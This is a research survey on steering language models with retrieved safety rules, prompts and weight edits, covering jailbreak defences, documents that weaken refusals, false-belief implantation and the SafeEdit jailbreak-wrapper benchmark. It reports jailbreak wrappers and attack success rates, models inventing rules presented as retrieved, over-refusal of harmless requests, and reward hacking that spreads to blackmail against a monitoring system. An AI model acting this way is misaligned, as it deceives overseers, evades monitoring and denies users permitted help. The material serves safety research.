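A longer list of search results is more likely to include the right rule, but it also includes more rules that don't apply. *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (2026) reports both effects for driving rules. When the search returned 16 results instead of five, it found 66% of the risk rules that applied to a scene, up from 18%, but the share of returned rules that applied to the scene fell from 11% to 8%. On another rule set, a wider search raised the share of applicable rules found only from 29% to 34%, while the share of returned rules that applied fell from 13% to 4%.

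Rules also depend on one another. In the driving study, even the search that found 66% of the risk rules found only 51% of the full chains of rules needed to reach a conclusion. The hospital's rule mentions a recorded approval, and a separate rule might specify who can give one. If the search returns only the first rule, the assistant may accept approval from anyone.

When the store is small, putting every rule in the prompt may work better than searching for relevant ones. In the Wikipedia experiment with Qwen3-30B, including all the extracted rules fixed 62.6% of the sentences, while similarity searches that returned 5, 10, 15 or 20 passages fixed 57.0%, 55.1%, 58.9% and 53.3%. But including every rule works less well as the list grows. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the invented rules fell from 45% with 100 rules in the prompt to 30% with 1,000.

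### Reading the rule and obeying it

Models can answer incorrectly even when retrieval is perfect. Yu and colleagues gave three larger models only the rules that each question needed, and the models answered 74% to 90% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and on whether the rules were in logical notation or English.

Questions that chain several rules together are harder. With 1,000 English rules in its prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 80% of questions that needed one rule and 47% of those that needed a chain. Searching again at each step did not fix this by itself. At 10,000 rules, two methods that searched repeatedly gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an average accuracy of 20% and 18%, about the same as the 19% from a single search. A version that had learned during training when to search and what to look for reached 57%. (MeLLo, an editor that keeps new facts outside the model, also searches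 once for each part of a question.)

These tests measure reasoning, and nothing in them gives the model a reason not to follow the rule. Safety rules often conflict with what the user wants, and this had a large effect in the clinical trials described earlier. Three models with a privacy policy in the prompt made many more needless lookups once a user merely claimed approval.

With a defence called Safety Context Retrieval, researchers can roughly separate cases where the search misses relevant examples from cases where the model doesn't follow the examples it receives. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, stored 50,000 harmful requests, each with a refusal. For every new request, the system uses text embeddings to find the four most similar stored requests and adds them to the prompt with their refusals.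 When a new kind of attack appears, developers add examples of it to the store and leave the model unchanged.

The researchers simulated three new kinds of attack, added 100 examples of each, and tested three small open-weight models on other prompts of the same kinds. The attacks' average success rates were as follows.

| Attack | No defence (%) | Fixed refusal examples (%) | Retrieved refusal examples (%) |
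|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| B | 53.4 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
| C | 58.3 | 20.3 | 9.7 |

For attack B, the search almost always found the right examples. In a preliminary test, it returned examples of the right attack nearly 100% of the time once the store held 8 to 16 of them, and the store held 100 in the main test. Attack B still succeeded 32.6% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B and 10.2% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B. Both models used the same store and search, so most of these successes probably occurred when the model had suitable examples in its prompt but complied with the attack anyway.

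The results show that protection carries over to new requests of an attack type already in the store. Plain refusals also helped against some other attack types. On four common types for which Chen and colleagues describe no dedicated examples, average attack success rates fell from 30–45% to 2.5–15.9%. The study doesn't test whether a stored refusal for one harm extends to a different but related harm, as it would need to for the hospital's re-identification request.

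*Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, ACL 2026) describes a system that detects attacks using a database of known examples. It uses the examples it retrieves to infer what the user is asking for and which strategy disguises the request. On harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, the system substantially reduced the effectiveness of two strong attacks while rejecting few harmless requests. Developers can add new attacks without training and can adjust how readily the system rejects a request. Inferring the hidden request also restates it in plainer terms, the step shown to be missing in the taxonomy experiment. A detector can also block a request without relying on the answering model to follow an example in its prompt.

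### Trained safety behind every missed rule

In the earlier formula, $C = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$, compliance depends on the retrieval rate $p$ and on how often the model complies when the rule is in its prompt ($a$) and when it is not ($b$). Missing a rule lowers compliance from $a$ to $b$, so the drop is smaller when $b$ is closer to $a$. In an invented example, the hospital's assistant complies 90% of the time with the rule in its prompt. The table gives total compliance for two models, which comply 40% and 80% of the time without the rule.

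| Retrieval rate $p$ | Compliance if $b=0.4$ | Compliance if $b=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.895 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

When the retrieval rate $p$ falls from 0.95 to 0.50, the weaker model loses 22.5 percentage points and the stronger one only 4.5. The loss always equals the fall in $p$ multiplied by $a-b$, so a retrieved rule matters most for behavior that training has not already made reliable. The result also depends on $b$, which comes from the model's training and any standing instructions in the system prompt. A system can therefore score well despite poor retrieval if the model would have refused most of the requests anyway.

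Turning the search off and running every test request is an easy way to estimate $b$, but the estimate can be too high. Suppose half the requests are plain and half are disguised. The search finds the rule for all the plain ones and for 60% of the disguised ones, so $p=0.80$. Without the rule, the model complies on 70% of the plain requests and 10% of the disguised ones, an average of 40%. Using that average in the formula predicts 80% compliance. But every missed request is disguised, so the correct value is $b=0.1$, and compliance is 74%. Any disguise that gets past both the search and the trained refusal produces this gap. Testers can avoid it by logging which requests the search missed and computing $b$ on those alone.

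A search that misses the right rule usually returns something else, and an assistant that retrieves rules often retrieves documents as well. This other text can change how often the model refuses, so $b$ has to describe a model with that text in its prompt.

### How ordinary documents weaken refusals

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first alone and then with five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. An automated judge labelled the answers. Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. For Llama-3-8B, the unsafe share rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. In the formula, $b$ would be 99.7% if measured on the model alone, but 90.8% when the model is used with the retrieved paragraphs.

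Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of the increase. The researchers judged 94.7% of the retrieved sets to be safe, yet Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with those sets. The rate was 31.5% with unsafe sets, but these were so rare that 81.8% of the model's unsafe answers were given with safe sets. The effect varied widely between models. With safe paragraphs, GPT-4o's share of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 11.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Gemma-7B's seemed to improve, falling from 3.4% to 2.2%, but this was partly because the model was bad at the task. It also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs.

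An and colleagues read samples of the unsafe answers based on safe paragraphs and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, as when it turned a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added harmful knowledge of its own, although the prompt told it to use only the paragraphs. They suggest that safety training rarely resembles a request to summarize sources, so the trained refusal doesn't carry over well to that task. This would fit the earlier account of fine-tuning, in which a refusal carries over to other inputs to the extent that the model represents them similarly, but the experiment doesn't test their explanation directly. Even one paragraph could change a model's behaviour noticeably, and more paragraphs tended to make it less safe.

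A later benchmark, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), tested five open-weight models on 346 harmful questions based on Wikipedia articles. It gave the models each question under four conditions: with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. The table shows how often answers from two of the models contained the specific harmful information.

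| Documents in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen-2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 15.9 |
| Contain the answer | 41.3 | 82.9 |
| Same topic, no answer | 4.3 | 17.3 |
| Random | 0.3 | 2.3 |

All five models were least safe when a document contained the answer. When the documents covered the same topic but didn't contain the answer, the share of responses that automated judges labelled harmful was about the same as without documents, or lower, for three models and slightly higher for Phi-4. Only Qwen-2.5-7B remained clearly less safe. In one case, it refused a question without documents, but when given documents on the same topic, it wrote that they lacked the information and then gave harmful advice from its own knowledge.

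This narrows the earlier finding. Safe documents can weaken a refusal, but on this evidence they do so reliably only in some models, and a long prompt is not enough to cause the effect. The two studies used different models and questions, which may explain some of the disagreement. They also sorted documents differently. An and colleagues counted a paragraph as unsafe only if two automated judges agreed, so some of their safe sets may have contained useful parts of a harmful answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept a question only if a check found that the documents on its topic did not answer it.

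The low figures for random documents also need careful interpretation, because many of those refusals cited missing information and might disappear once the search found a better document. The hospital should check why its assistant refuses, since "the file doesn't contain her address" is not compliance with a privacy rule.

Neither study put a safety rule in the prompt beside the documents, so they don't show how much of the lost safety a retrieved rule would restore.

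### Letting the model decide when to look

A system can also leave the search to the model. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, Adaptive Safe Context Learning, built on Qwen3 models. The prompt describes a tool that searches 107 safety rules. The model reads the request, decides whether to call the tool and, if so, writes the search query. The tool returns three rules by default, and the model reasons about whether they apply before it answers.

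The model can restate a request in the language of the rules when it searches for them, but the ranking of results remains imprecise. When asked to write a fictional plan for obtaining a secure building's floor plan, the model searched for "unauthorized access to secure facilities". The tool returned rules about bypassing safety mechanisms, exploiting security vulnerabilities and leaking secrets, with similarity scores of 88.2%, 88.1% and 87.9%. None of the three rules mentions buildings, and their scores differ by at most 0.3 percentage points.

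The researchers first gave the tool to untrained models. They then trained the models to imitate good examples of searching and answering, and finally used reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B over five safety tests and five over-refusal tests.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
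|---|---|---|
| No safety instructions | 68.9 | 5.1 |
| One-sentence safety reminder | 84.2 | 12.7 |
| Search tool, no extra training | 96.6 | 22.7 |
| Search tool, imitation training | 97.2 | 15.0 |
| Search tool, imitation and reinforcement learning | 99.0 | 4.3 |

Access to the rules accounted for most of the gain in safety, since the untrained model with the tool already gave safe answers 96.6% of the time. But it also refused more harmless requests, as did models that automatically received three rules with every request. In this case, training mainly taught the model when the rules did not apply. Imitation training cut refusals of harmless requests by about 8 percentage points, and reinforcement learning cut them by nearly 11 more, to slightly below the rate of the model without safety instructions.

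The final figures may overstate how well the method works. Qwen3Guard, the classifier that scored the tests, also supplied the main rewards during reinforcement learning, so the model may have learned to produce answers that this classifier scores well. The largest fall in over-refusal, from 43.8% after imitation training to 5.2%, was on OR-Bench-Hard, and the harmless training prompts came from a larger OR-Bench set. On XSTest, which supplied no training prompts, the fall was smaller but still substantial, from 12.4% to 5.6%.

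A model that controls the search can also fail by not searching, so $p$ in the formula becomes the probability that the model searches multiplied by the probability that its query finds the rule. Some untrained models invented rules and presented them as retrieved, so Wang and colleagues set the reward to zero for such answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the models search more and more, but a penalty of 0.1 for searching on harmless prompts made Qwen3-4B stop searching on them entirely within 50 training steps. The researchers settled on a method that gives more weight to whichever choice, searching or answering directly, is rarer among the model's attempts at a prompt. This method kept the search rate about 10% below that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

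They also trained models on similar material with every search removed, so that the reasoning referred to safety guidelines the model was supposed to know. When that version included imitation training, the main drawback they report is weaker general reasoning rather than weaker safety. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think a model trained to search is safer than one trained directly on the same rules.

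## What edited facts show about rewording and inference

Facts allow a cleaner comparison between prompting a model and changing its weights than safety rules do, because anyone can check a fact's consequences without judging whether a question falls within its scope. In most experiments that made this comparison, models drew more inferences from a new fact in the prompt than from the same fact edited into the weights. But some small models used the prompt poorly, and some inferences stayed hard with either method. Training also worked about as well as prompting when the training data stated the fact's consequences.

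### Six tests of one new fact

Cohen and colleagues use one example edit to illustrate the six criteria of RippleEdits, their 2023 benchmark. The edit adds the invented fact that the musician Prince has a sibling named Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, because the relation runs both ways |
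| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Carminowe's profession now counts |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe now counts, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Carminowe now counts |
| Preservation | Which other siblings does Prince have? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
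| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Preservation and relation specificity check that old answers survive. The other four criteria check that the new fact spreads.

Cohen and colleagues tested three weight editors. ROME rewrites one matrix, MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and several layers, and MEND trains a second network to turn a fine-tuning step into a narrower edit. The researchers kept only the edits that a model could repeat and the questions it had answered correctly before the edit. Average accuracy was still only 38% to 66%. With GPT-2, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalization and about 38% on each kind of compositionality. It scored 37.6% on relation specificity, so adding a sibling often made the model answer wrongly about the mother.

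Accuracy was much higher for aliases, at least 86.8% in every setting. This seems to conflict with the earlier result that rephrasing the subject cut ROME's success on LLaMA-2 to 61%, but the models and the scoring differed. Cohen and colleagues accepted any output of up to 20 tokens that contained the right name, and such lenient scoring can inflate editing results.

They also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact. Averaged over the benchmark, this method beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA-7B. With GPT-3 it averaged 78% to 90%, depending on the set of facts. It was weakest on logical generalization, where GPT-3 scored 69% on one set and 31% and 33% on the other two. In a sample of 100 such questions, GPT-3 declined to answer 49% of the time.

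The two methods also failed differently. In a sample of LLaMA's failures after ROME edits, 34.5% were wrong names or unrelated text, and 20.5% were the old answer. With the fact in the prompt, these shares fell to 18% and 11%, and most of the remaining failures were answers such as "unknown".

The comparison leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-J because too few in-context edits on those models yielded usable tests. This favours the prompt. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) later tested GPT-J on the benchmark's popular subjects, and putting the fact in the prompt scored 26.1%, against 48.4% for ROME. With Vicuna-7B, the prompt did better than ROME, at 82.0% against 68.7%. A model has to be good at using its prompt before a fact placed there can have much effect.

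Some of the failures may also come from the benchmark. Many answers depend on an intermediate fact from Wikidata, a public database. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *ChainEdit* that the model may have learned a different version of that fact. If it places a university in the wrong city, it will also give the wrong city for where a graduate studied, even when the edit worked.

### A new fact as one step in a question

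*MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the second well-known benchmark from that year, avoids part of this problem by using only chains of facts that GPT-J could recall one by one. Each question takes two to four steps, and the benchmark edits one to four of the facts behind it. For example, when Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" must also change. These are the results for GPT-J with invented facts.

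| Method | Edited facts recalled (%) | Multi-step questions correct (%) | Correct with written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (old answers) | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The editing method that was best at getting a model to recall edited facts was among the worst at getting it to use them. The low scores are also inflated, since a question counted as correct if the model got any one of its three wordings right. On a second set, which used real changes such as new heads of government, a model edited with ROME recalled every edited fact but answered 0.3% of the multi-step questions correctly.

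Written reasoning helped ROME in particular. When the model writes "The British Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak" as a separate step, the edited fact is in its context for the steps that follow. The fact seems much harder to use when the model has to combine it with another one without writing out the steps.

### Looking up each step

Zhong and colleagues built MeLLo to take advantage of this. It leaves the model unchanged and stores the edits as sentences in a searchable list. It handles the question about the prime minister's spouse as follows.

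1. The model writes the first subquestion, "Who is the British Prime Minister?", and gives a tentative answer from its weights, "Boris Johnson".
2. The system uses the subquestion as a search query and returns the stored sentence closest to it, "The British Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak".
3. The model checks whether that sentence contradicts its tentative answer. It does, so the model changes the answer to Sunak.
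4. The model writes the next subquestion, "Who is Rishi Sunak married to?", and answers it. The search again returns the closest sentence in the list, but this one concerns something else, so the model keeps its own answer.

The check in the third step gives MeLLo its locality, because the search always returns something, relevant or not.

With the edits for a single question in the list, MeLLo raised GPT-J's accuracy on invented facts to 38.9%, compared with 11.8% for MEMIT with written reasoning. When the list held the edits for 3,000 questions, GPT-J's accuracy fell to 14.2%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 52.1% to 30.9%. On the real changes, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only from 91.1% to 85.5% as the list grew to cover 1,868 questions. Each of those questions involved one edit, whereas the invented ones could involve four, and MeLLo has to find every edit that a question needs. If each lookup succeeds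 90% of the time, four independent lookups all succeed only 66% of the time.

A model can have a new fact in its prompt and still fail to reason from it. When Zhao and colleagues gave Vicuna-7B "Imagine that" followed by the new fact, it answered 20.6% of the invented questions correctly. When also told to think step by step, it scored 20.0%. Accuracy rose to 87.3% when the prompt also contained five worked examples, each with a new fact, a question, the reasoning and the answer. The examples came from the same benchmark, so some of the gain probably reflects familiarity with its question types. Still, the new fact was in the prompt every time, and only the prompt with examples showed the model how to use such a fact.

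### Why the place of an edit matters

In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (January 2026), He, Chen and colleagues investigated why ROME edits fail on questions that chain facts together. They tested GPT-J on two-step questions, such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" They edited either the first fact, making the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, or the second, placing the Burj Khalifa in Spain. The prompt encouraged the model to answer without writing out its reasoning.

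| Layer edited | First fact edited: reworded question about it (%) | First fact edited: two-step question (%) | Second fact edited: reworded question about it (%) | Second fact edited: two-step question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| Six layers at once | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

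After an edit to the first fact at layer 5, the model correctly answered 92.5% of questions about that fact and 90.8% of questions about the second. It answered 28.3% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with the roughly 84% expected if it could combine the two facts freely.

He and colleagues explain much of the pattern by the order of a model's steps. The model identifies the building in its early layers and looks up the building's country in later ones. An edit to the second fact at layer 5 comes too early, before the model has identified the building. An edit at layer 20 comes late enough but carries over badly to new wording. How strongly a ROME edit applies depends on how closely the keys match, and the keys for the original and reworded questions had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at layer 5 and 0.50 at layer 25.

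They found another problem when they edited the first fact. The edited answer was often so strong that the model named the Eiffel Tower instead of France. After an edit at layer 5, the edited answer outranked the correct country in 29.8% of the questions where that country would otherwise have ranked first, compared with 3.2% for the unedited model.

Writing the same fact into six layers raised average accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1%, the best result for a single layer, to 31.6%. But on a separate test, the share of facts about neighbouring subjects that survived the edit fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's text became much more repetitive. A fact in the prompt avoids the ordering problem, at least in principle, because the attention blocks in every layer have access to it.

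### The same data in the prompt and in training

ROME and related methods are unusual ways to train a model, so their failures are weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either as fine-tuning data or in its prompt. Most of the test material used nonsense words, so the model could not have learned the answers earlier.

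The largest gap between prompting and fine-tuning appeared with invented celebrities. The model read descriptions that gave the name first, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and then had to choose which of four names matched a description. It was nearly always right with the descriptions in its prompt and almost never right after fine-tuning on them. The fine-tuned model did worse than the 25% expected from guessing because it preferred other names that had followed descriptions during training. Part of the gap therefore comes from the choice of wrong answers, and a simpler test with nonsense comparisons ("femp are more dangerous than glon") showed a smaller advantage for the prompt.

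A third dataset described an invented world of 110 categories in about 2,200 short documents. The prompt had a moderate advantage on reversals and on syllogisms, in which the model combines two facts about categories. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other facts in the documents also pointed to the answer. The hardest questions were about categories for which the training data gave only the parent category. A model that knows only that a "grud" is an "abme" has to infer everything else about gruds from what it knows about abmes. The model did poorly on these questions with either method, and the prompt helped very little.

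Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with an invented procedure for transforming formulas, similar to taking a derivative. The model saw examples of some combinations of the procedure's rules and had to apply other combinations. Putting the examples in the prompt again worked better than training on them, especially when there were few examples. Applying a procedure is closer to following a safety rule than recalling a fact is, though this task put no pressure on the model to break the rules.

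The results differ when a model has to learn a pattern from examples. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, artificial languages made of symbol strings that followed a hidden grammar. They tested whether each model gave new valid strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random valid string above a random invalid one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect.

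After fine-tuning on enough strings (512, for example), every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. With the same number of examples, fine-tuning scored higher than prompting in most models, and prompting came close in a few. Replacing the symbols with rare ones lowered scores more for prompting than for fine-tuning, although the grammar was the same.

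Ghosh and colleagues then changed one to five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the resulting languages without further training. On these languages, fine-tuning lost its advantage and performed about as well as prompting. Both methods did well only on the language closest to the original.

Lampinen and colleagues mostly state a fact and ask what follows from it, while Ghosh and colleagues give examples and leave the model to find the rule. A retrieved rule can take either form. The hospital could store its privacy rule as a sentence or as a set of refused requests, and the results for stated facts apply better to the sentence. The models also differ. Gemini 1.5 Flash, though old by now, had instruction training, whereas the models that learned the artificial languages were small and had no such training.

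### Writing the consequences into the training data

If a model can work out consequences from text in its prompt, developers can have it do so in advance and train on the results. Lampinen and colleagues tried this by prompting a model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences, and by putting the whole dataset in its prompt and asking for everything that followed from a given document. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences, which only stated what the data already implied, closed most of the gap and in many cases did better than putting the data in the prompt. It even improved answers to reworded questions that needed no inference.

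Dong and colleagues applied the same idea to editing with a system called ChainEdit. It finds regularities in Wikidata, for example that a person's mother is usually the spouse of the person's father, and prompts the language model to judge which of them hold in general. When someone changes who a person's father is, the system infers the new mother and edits her in too. With Llama-3-8B and MEMIT, logical generalization on RippleEdits rose from 18.6% to 58.7%. Success on the original edit fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT works poorly with several edits to one subject, but a modified version kept it at 98.2%.

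ChainEdit's gain came almost entirely on questions whose answers it had written into the model. With the same model and editor, accuracy on questions that combined the edited fact with others rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%. Logic also doesn't settle every case. If an edit makes two people siblings, the first could be given the second's father, or the second the first's, but not both. ChainEdit's rules can represent each possibility, but someone still has to choose between them.

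### Facts trained in through thousands of documents

The most thorough way to write out a fact's consequences for a model is to invent a large set of documents in which the fact is true. Training on them is called synthetic document fine-tuning. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with prompting and with AlphaEdit, a newer weight editor. The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents, which the researchers mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

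One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested its indirect use in three ways.

- **Tasks:** writing code for a smart oven.
- **Consequences:** describing the safety rules for commercial kitchens, without any mention of the fact in the question.
- **Estimates:** calculating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how long ovens last at their usual temperature.

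Both prompting and document training led the model to use most of the false facts in all three settings, except that the most absurd facts did worse in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit did badly throughout. Like other weight editors, it is designed for single associations, so the researchers had to cut each detailed story into short sentences. This made the test harder for AlphaEdit than a normal edit would be. The researchers tried many versions of each sentence, but this did not consistently improve the results.

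Both the number and the variety of the documents mattered. Models typically learned the facts after somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. To test variety, the researchers kept the total at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate the documents. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. These paraphrases worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Testing only with direct questions can therefore make a model trained on paraphrases look successful even if it does poorly on tasks that depend on the fact.

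When challenged, the models often abandoned false facts given in the prompt but mostly kept those learned through document training, unless the trained facts contradicted basic knowledge. Slocum and colleagues told the models to reason from first principles, asked them to find errors in text that contained the false fact, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text. Training also made some models mention the new fact in answers to loosely related questions. The web pages and a special marker at the start of each document reduced this.

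*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) combines the two approaches. The researchers trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting a short statement of the fact in a tag before each document. They then put new facts in the tag. Qwen3-8B answered simple questions in line with these new facts, without attributing them to the prompt, 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. For most kinds of fact, the trained model nearly matched models trained on each fact separately in using the facts to reason about consequences and make estimates. It abandoned the facts more often than those models did when a user pushed back.

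The 9% makes the untrained model look worse than it was. Sutradhar and Roger wanted the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge, so they counted an answer as a failure if it mentioned the prompt as the source. The untrained model often accepted the fact but said where it came from. This would not be a fault when applying a safety rule, and an assistant that says "the hospital's policy requires a recorded approval" is easier to check. A more useful result for safety is that training on many different facts made the model better at using facts it had never seen. Developers might train a model in the same way to apply whatever rule its prompt contains, though Sutradhar and Roger did not try this.

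### From facts to rules of conduct

Slocum and colleagues note that they did not test beliefs about what a model ought to do. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, came closer to conduct by studying reward hacking, in which a model passes a programming test by a trick instead of solving the problem. A model that learns this in training can start to misbehave elsewhere, for example by blackmailing someone to stop a new monitoring system. Earlier work had found that this wider misbehavior mostly disappears if the system prompt during training says that the tricks are acceptable. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents that conveyed the same message beforehand would have the same effect.

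They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 such documents and then rewarded it for the tricks. The documents had worked according to behavioural tests, in which the model described reward hacking favourably and defended that view in debate. But after being rewarded for the tricks, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. It scored 0.37 to 0.55 on an index of misbehaviour across four runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. Models with the message in their system prompt during training scored about as low as models that had never learned the tricks.

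In a control experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did shift the model towards those views after later training. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association but do not easily override an old one. The experiment shows that a model can display a new belief in behavioural tests like those for facts without that belief steering later training as the researchers intended. Because it measures the effect on later training, not whether the model obeys a rule in ordinary use, it does not show that prompts control behaviour better in general.

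For the hospital, the most useful lesson from the factual work is to vary the training data. Fifty rewordings of "I can't release that record" would resemble the paraphrases that failed in indirect use. The data should also contain re-identification requests, database joins that expose names, and emails to outside addresses, in varied formats. A model with the policy in its prompt could write many of these cases. It is reasonable to expect this to help with conduct too, because fine-tuning changes the same weights whether the text states a fact or refuses a request. But the held-out categories in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues suggest that it may not help with harms nobody wrote down. If the model has learned only that re-identification is a kind of disclosure, it may not apply the rest of what it learned about disclosures.

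MeLLo's lookups resemble a search for rules before each tool call, but a retrieved rule can be harder to apply than a retrieved fact. MeLLo compares two answers to the same question, and a contradiction between them is usually obvious. Whether an email breaks the privacy rule depends on its recipient, its contents and any approval on file, and the model may need other tools to check these.

The results on resistance to challenge apply least well to safety rules. A false fact in the prompt conflicts with what the model learned about the world, so it is no surprise that the model abandons it when challenged. The hospital's rule isn't false, and a user who wants a record will seldom claim that it is. The user is more likely to claim to have approval, as in the clinical trials described earlier, and so invoke the rule's exception without disputing the rule.

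Better inference would also do little to prevent leaks by a model that recognizes private information and reveals it anyway, as GPT-4o sometimes did in the privacy study described earlier.

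## Editing one refusal into a model and testing it on other requests

Researchers can also edit a refusal into a model instead of a fact. They take one harmful request, change the model's weights until it refuses that request, and then check what else it refuses. In the main experiments, a single edit carried over much better to new harmful questions disguised in the same way than to questions disguised in new ways. Later tests showed that some of the answers counted as safe were broken text, and that the editing method whose refusals carried over most widely could also make a model refuse harmless instructions.

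### How SafeEdit varies one request

Wang and colleagues built the SafeEdit benchmark for their detoxification experiments. It covers nine categories: offensiveness, bias, physical harm, mental harm, illegal activity, unethical conduct, privacy violations, pornography and political sensitivity. They used GPT-4 to write 60 harmful questions for each category. They also collected 48 wrappers, which are texts placed around a question to keep the model from refusing it. Most set up a role play or other pretence.

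Each of the 1,350 test cases puts one question in one wrapper. The researchers edit the model on a single case, test it, and return to the original model before the next edit. Besides the edited case itself, they test four variations:

- the question without its wrapper
- the same question in a new wrapper
- a new harmful question in the same wrapper
- a new question in a new wrapper

Suppose a user hides "Send me Maria Keller's full record" in a request to write a scene for a play. A tester can vary the prompt by replacing the request for the record with another harmful request or by changing the scene around it.

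A classifier with an accuracy of about 97% labels each answer safe or unsafe. It checks only for harm, so an answer can count as safe without being a sensible refusal.

### How DINM makes the edit

Wang and colleagues designed DINM for requests that name no subject to edit. *DELMAN* (2025) handles such requests differently, by tying particular harmful words to safe responses. DINM works in four steps.

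1. **Choose a layer.** Compare the model's internal states for a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request, and pick the layer where they are furthest apart. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, this was layer 29 for 1,147 of the 1,350 cases. In Mistral-7B it was always the last layer.
2. **Free one matrix.** Allow changes only to the second MLP matrix in that layer, the kind of matrix that ROME edits, and freeze everything else.
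3. **Add a reminder to the prompt.** Put a short text $S$ after every request, telling the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable.
4. **Train for ten steps** on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-c\,\log P_{W'}(Y_{\text{safe}}\mid X,S)\;+\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{W'}(\cdot\mid q,S)\,\big\|\,P_{W}(\cdot\mid q,S)\big).$$

Here $X$ is the harmful request in its wrapper, $Y_{\text{safe}}$ is the refusal, $q$ is an ordinary request, and $W$ and $W'$ are the weights before and after the change. The first part falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The KL divergence in the second part measures how much the model's predictions for the ordinary request have changed, and is zero if they haven't. The constant $c$, set to 0.1, balances the two parts.

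### New questions and new wrappers

The table gives the share of safe answers from LLaMA2-7B-Chat. FT-L is a simpler editor that fine-tunes part of one layer, and MEND is one of the editors from the factual tests.

| Test | No edit (%) | FT-L (%) | MEND (%) | DINM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited case | 44.4 | 97.7 | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Question alone | 84.3 | 89.7 | 87.1 | 95.6 |
| New question, same wrapper | 46.6 | 96.5 | 89.0 | 96.6 |
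| Same question, new wrapper | 22.0 | 47.5 | 42.9 | 77.3 |
| New question, new wrapper | 21.2 | 38.8 | 30.9 | 77.5 |

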